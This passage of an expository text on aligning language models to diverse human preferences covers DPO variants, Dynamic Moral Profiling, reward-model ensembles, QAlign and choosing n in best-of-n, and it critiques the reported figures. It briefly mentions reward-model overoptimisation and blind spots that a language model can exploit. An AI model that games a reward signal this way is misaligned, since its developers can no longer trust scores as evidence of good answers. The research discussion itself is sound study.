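One experiment used the new method to train Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on a public set of comparisons. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same P* without a separate reward model. When asked for very short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some of them with garbled words. The new method added variety with much less garbling.

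Quality was highest for values of v between τ and 1, and fell as the model approached full proportionality. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise in the data caused the fall. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in this data set, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. Favouring the majority helps when disagreement comes from error, because it works like a majority vote, but it silences a group when the disagreement is real. We can't distinguish the two cases from a single verdict per rater, so the best v for story quality may not be the fairest one.

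### Drawing a value profile before judging

Dynamic Moral Profiling, from Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, is closer to posterior sampling because it draws values before reaching a judgement. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with 51,776 judgements and explanations from commenters, or 32 per dilemma. They sorted the values in the explanations into 60 types, such as autonomy, loyalty and privacy. The method then has three steps:

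1. For each topic, fit a distribution over the 60 values. Its prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one, centred here on how often people mention each value overall.
2. For each human judgement on a dilemma, draw a profile of important values and their weights from the distribution for its topic.
3. Tell the language model to judge the dilemma by that profile.

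The measure is the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that call the behaviour acceptable. The gap averaged 22 percentage points for the best alternative, a council that pooled answers from different language models. Profiling reduced the average to 8 points, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3 per cent improvement. Where people were most divided, the gap fell from 31 points to 5.

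The 8-point figure comes from the best of five settings for how closely each topic had to follow the overall frequencies, and the other four gave gaps of 11.6 to 18.2 points. The test on 300 further dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 to 11 points, is a better guide to new cases. The 5-point figure is surprisingly low, because 32 independent answers to an evenly divided dilemma would miss the human share by about 7 points on average, even if the model's chance of answering "acceptable" matched that share exactly. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the difference, but the result needs an independent check.

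The experiment also doesn't show that drawing a profile is better than the other rules, because the council had no value profiles. A direct test would compare random profiles with the most common profile, as in the MAP rule, or with judgements based on an average over profiles. Russo and colleagues also tried drawing profiles from six broad moral categories instead of 60 values, but this did no better than the existing baselines, so the detail of the profiles matters and random drawing alone doesn't explain the gain. The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the original gap may be different in newer ones.

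Profiling can give two people opposite judgements on the same dilemma, which makes each answer less decisive. Russo and colleagues therefore tested a version that combines several profiles into one answer. They asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary answer on five dilemmas each. People rated the combined answer as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred it in only 51.6 per cent of comparisons. The paper reports that preference as statistically significant, but the split was 258 to 242, and one at least that uneven would occur about half the time if people had no preference.

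### Matching opinions when one action affects everyone

In all these experiments, success means matching the spread of human opinion. That is a reasonable aim for a model that people use to learn what others think, but it is harder to defend for a system that acts.

Suppose 60 per cent of the club's members find a plan acceptable and 40 per cent don't. A system that carried out such plans 60 per cent of the time would get a perfect score, even though the majority would always want them carried out and the minority never would. The measure also ignores how much each side stands to lose, so the score would still be perfect if the plan slightly pleased the majority and ruined the minority.

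A proportional lottery may still be fair when people have equal claims to a say, but that depends on arguments about claims, which agreement with survey results can't settle. The Reddit judgements are even further from a collective decision, because commenters were judging a stranger's actions and had nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. They were also mostly English speakers who like to discuss such matters online, so matching their opinions doesn't mean matching those of everyone an action affects.

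### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The experiments so far use a single reward model or none. Developers can keep part of the posterior by training several reward models on the same comparisons, from different random starting points. This collection is called an ensemble, and the spread of its scores is a rough measure of doubt. A cautious developer can then rank answers by

average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

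If the trustee's four readings were four reward models, weighted by their probabilities, medical research would score 6.4 − 2.8k and the mixed fund would score 5.0. The mixed fund would score higher once k passed about 0.49.

This rule resembles the worst-case rules, but it also penalises unusually good results. An option worth 10 under h4 and 5 under the other readings is never worse than the mixed fund and sometimes better. But its average is 5.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so at k = 0.5 it scores 4.75 and ranks below the mixed fund. CVaR would never rank it lower, because CVaR depends only on the worst results.

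Researchers compare ensembles with a single reward model and judge them mainly by robustness. In 2024 Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that ensembles handle questions unlike those in training better than a single model does, but still have blind spots that a language model can exploit.

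One reason is that all the reward models learn from the same comparisons. If raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, every model in the ensemble could learn that preference. Their scores would then agree, and the penalty for uncertainty would be close to zero where the developers most needed it. The penalty can also be too large. In the *UBP2* experiments, it seems to have ruled out good but unfamiliar plans.

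### Sampling many answers and choosing one

Faria and Smith apply the formula for P* without retraining the language model. Their program, QAlign, works on one question at a time:

1. The language model writes an answer.
2. The program picks a random point in the answer, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts the new version with probability exp((new score − old score) / τ) × (old length / new length), or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
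4. After many repetitions, the versions it has kept approximate a sample from P*.

The program draws several answers and chooses one of them, although the paper's title suggests that it simply gives the user a single draw. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, it chooses the most common final answer. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and counting them together resembles the most-probably-best rule. For open-ended tasks, it chooses the answer that is most similar, on average, to the others. This is an expected-utility rule with similarity in place of utility.

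The main alternative to QAlign is best-of-n, which generates n independent answers and picks the one with the highest score. Faria and Smith show, under strong assumptions, that its results roughly follow the formula for P* with a τ that shrinks as n grows. Increasing n therefore makes the results depend more on the reward model, including its mistakes. QAlign instead keeps τ fixed and uses extra computation to approximate the distribution for that τ more closely.

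The experiments tested the methods on five sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge, common misconceptions and following instructions. Each method used 1,024 answers per question from the same eight-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5 |
| Vote weighted by the reward model | 59.2 |
| Majority vote without the reward model | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 67.1 |

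Best-of-n scored 13.6 points less than QAlign and 8.8 points less than a plain majority vote, so much of QAlign's advantage came from not simply choosing the answer with the highest score. The weighted vote targets the same P* as QAlign by reweighting ordinary answers, which works badly when good answers are rare. With a majority vote, a version of the model retrained with DPO reached 65.6 per cent and scored narrowly higher than QAlign on three of the five sets.

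These results concern expected accuracy and robustness to a flawed reward model. They support using a whole distribution to choose one answer, which is different from acting on a single draw. Most of the questions had a correct answer that independent attempts could converge on, but people with different values have no such reason to converge, and a majority vote among them would favour the largest group.

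### How many answers to compare

Best-of-n is still attractive because it is simple and works with models that developers can't retrain. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, ask how large n should be. Their data consist of past questions with one answer each and its true quality. From these, and from fresh answers that the reward model scores, they estimate how well each n would do. They compare two ways of choosing:

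- Choose the n with the highest estimated value. This is the expected-utility rule applied to the choice of n.
- Calculate a lower confidence bound on how much each n would improve on a single answer, and choose the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, use a single answer.

The second rule guards against errors in the estimates and has a safe default. Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on school mathematics problems, where true quality means a correct answer, with n up to 256. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving a single answer. A run counts as a loss if overall accuracy fell.

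| Rule | Qwen3.5-4B, poor reward model | Runs with a loss | Qwen3.5-4B, good reward model | Gemma-2-2B, good reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use n = 256 | −1.50 | 100% | +3.11 | +23.71 |
| Highest estimated value | −0.82 | 73% | +2.91 | +22.91 |
| Highest lower bound | −0.19 | 14% | +2.23 | +20.57 |

With the poor reward model, generating more than one answer (n > 1) did harm, but the cautious rule avoided most of it. With a good reward model, no rule caused a loss in any run, but the cautious rule gave up some of the gain.

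In theory, the cautious rule should cause a loss in at most about 5 per cent of runs when there is enough data. The observed rate was 14 per cent, probably because the confidence intervals were too narrow for large n. A different estimator with wider intervals reduced the rate to 1 per cent, but gained only 0.38 of the possible 3.11 points when Qwen3.5-4B had the good reward model.

The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so a choice of n can pass the test while making answers worse for a minority of users. The guarantee also requires some record of true quality, such as an answer key in mathematics. For questions of value, developers would have to use people's ratings instead. The lower bound would protect against having too few ratings, but not against ratings that misrepresent what people value.
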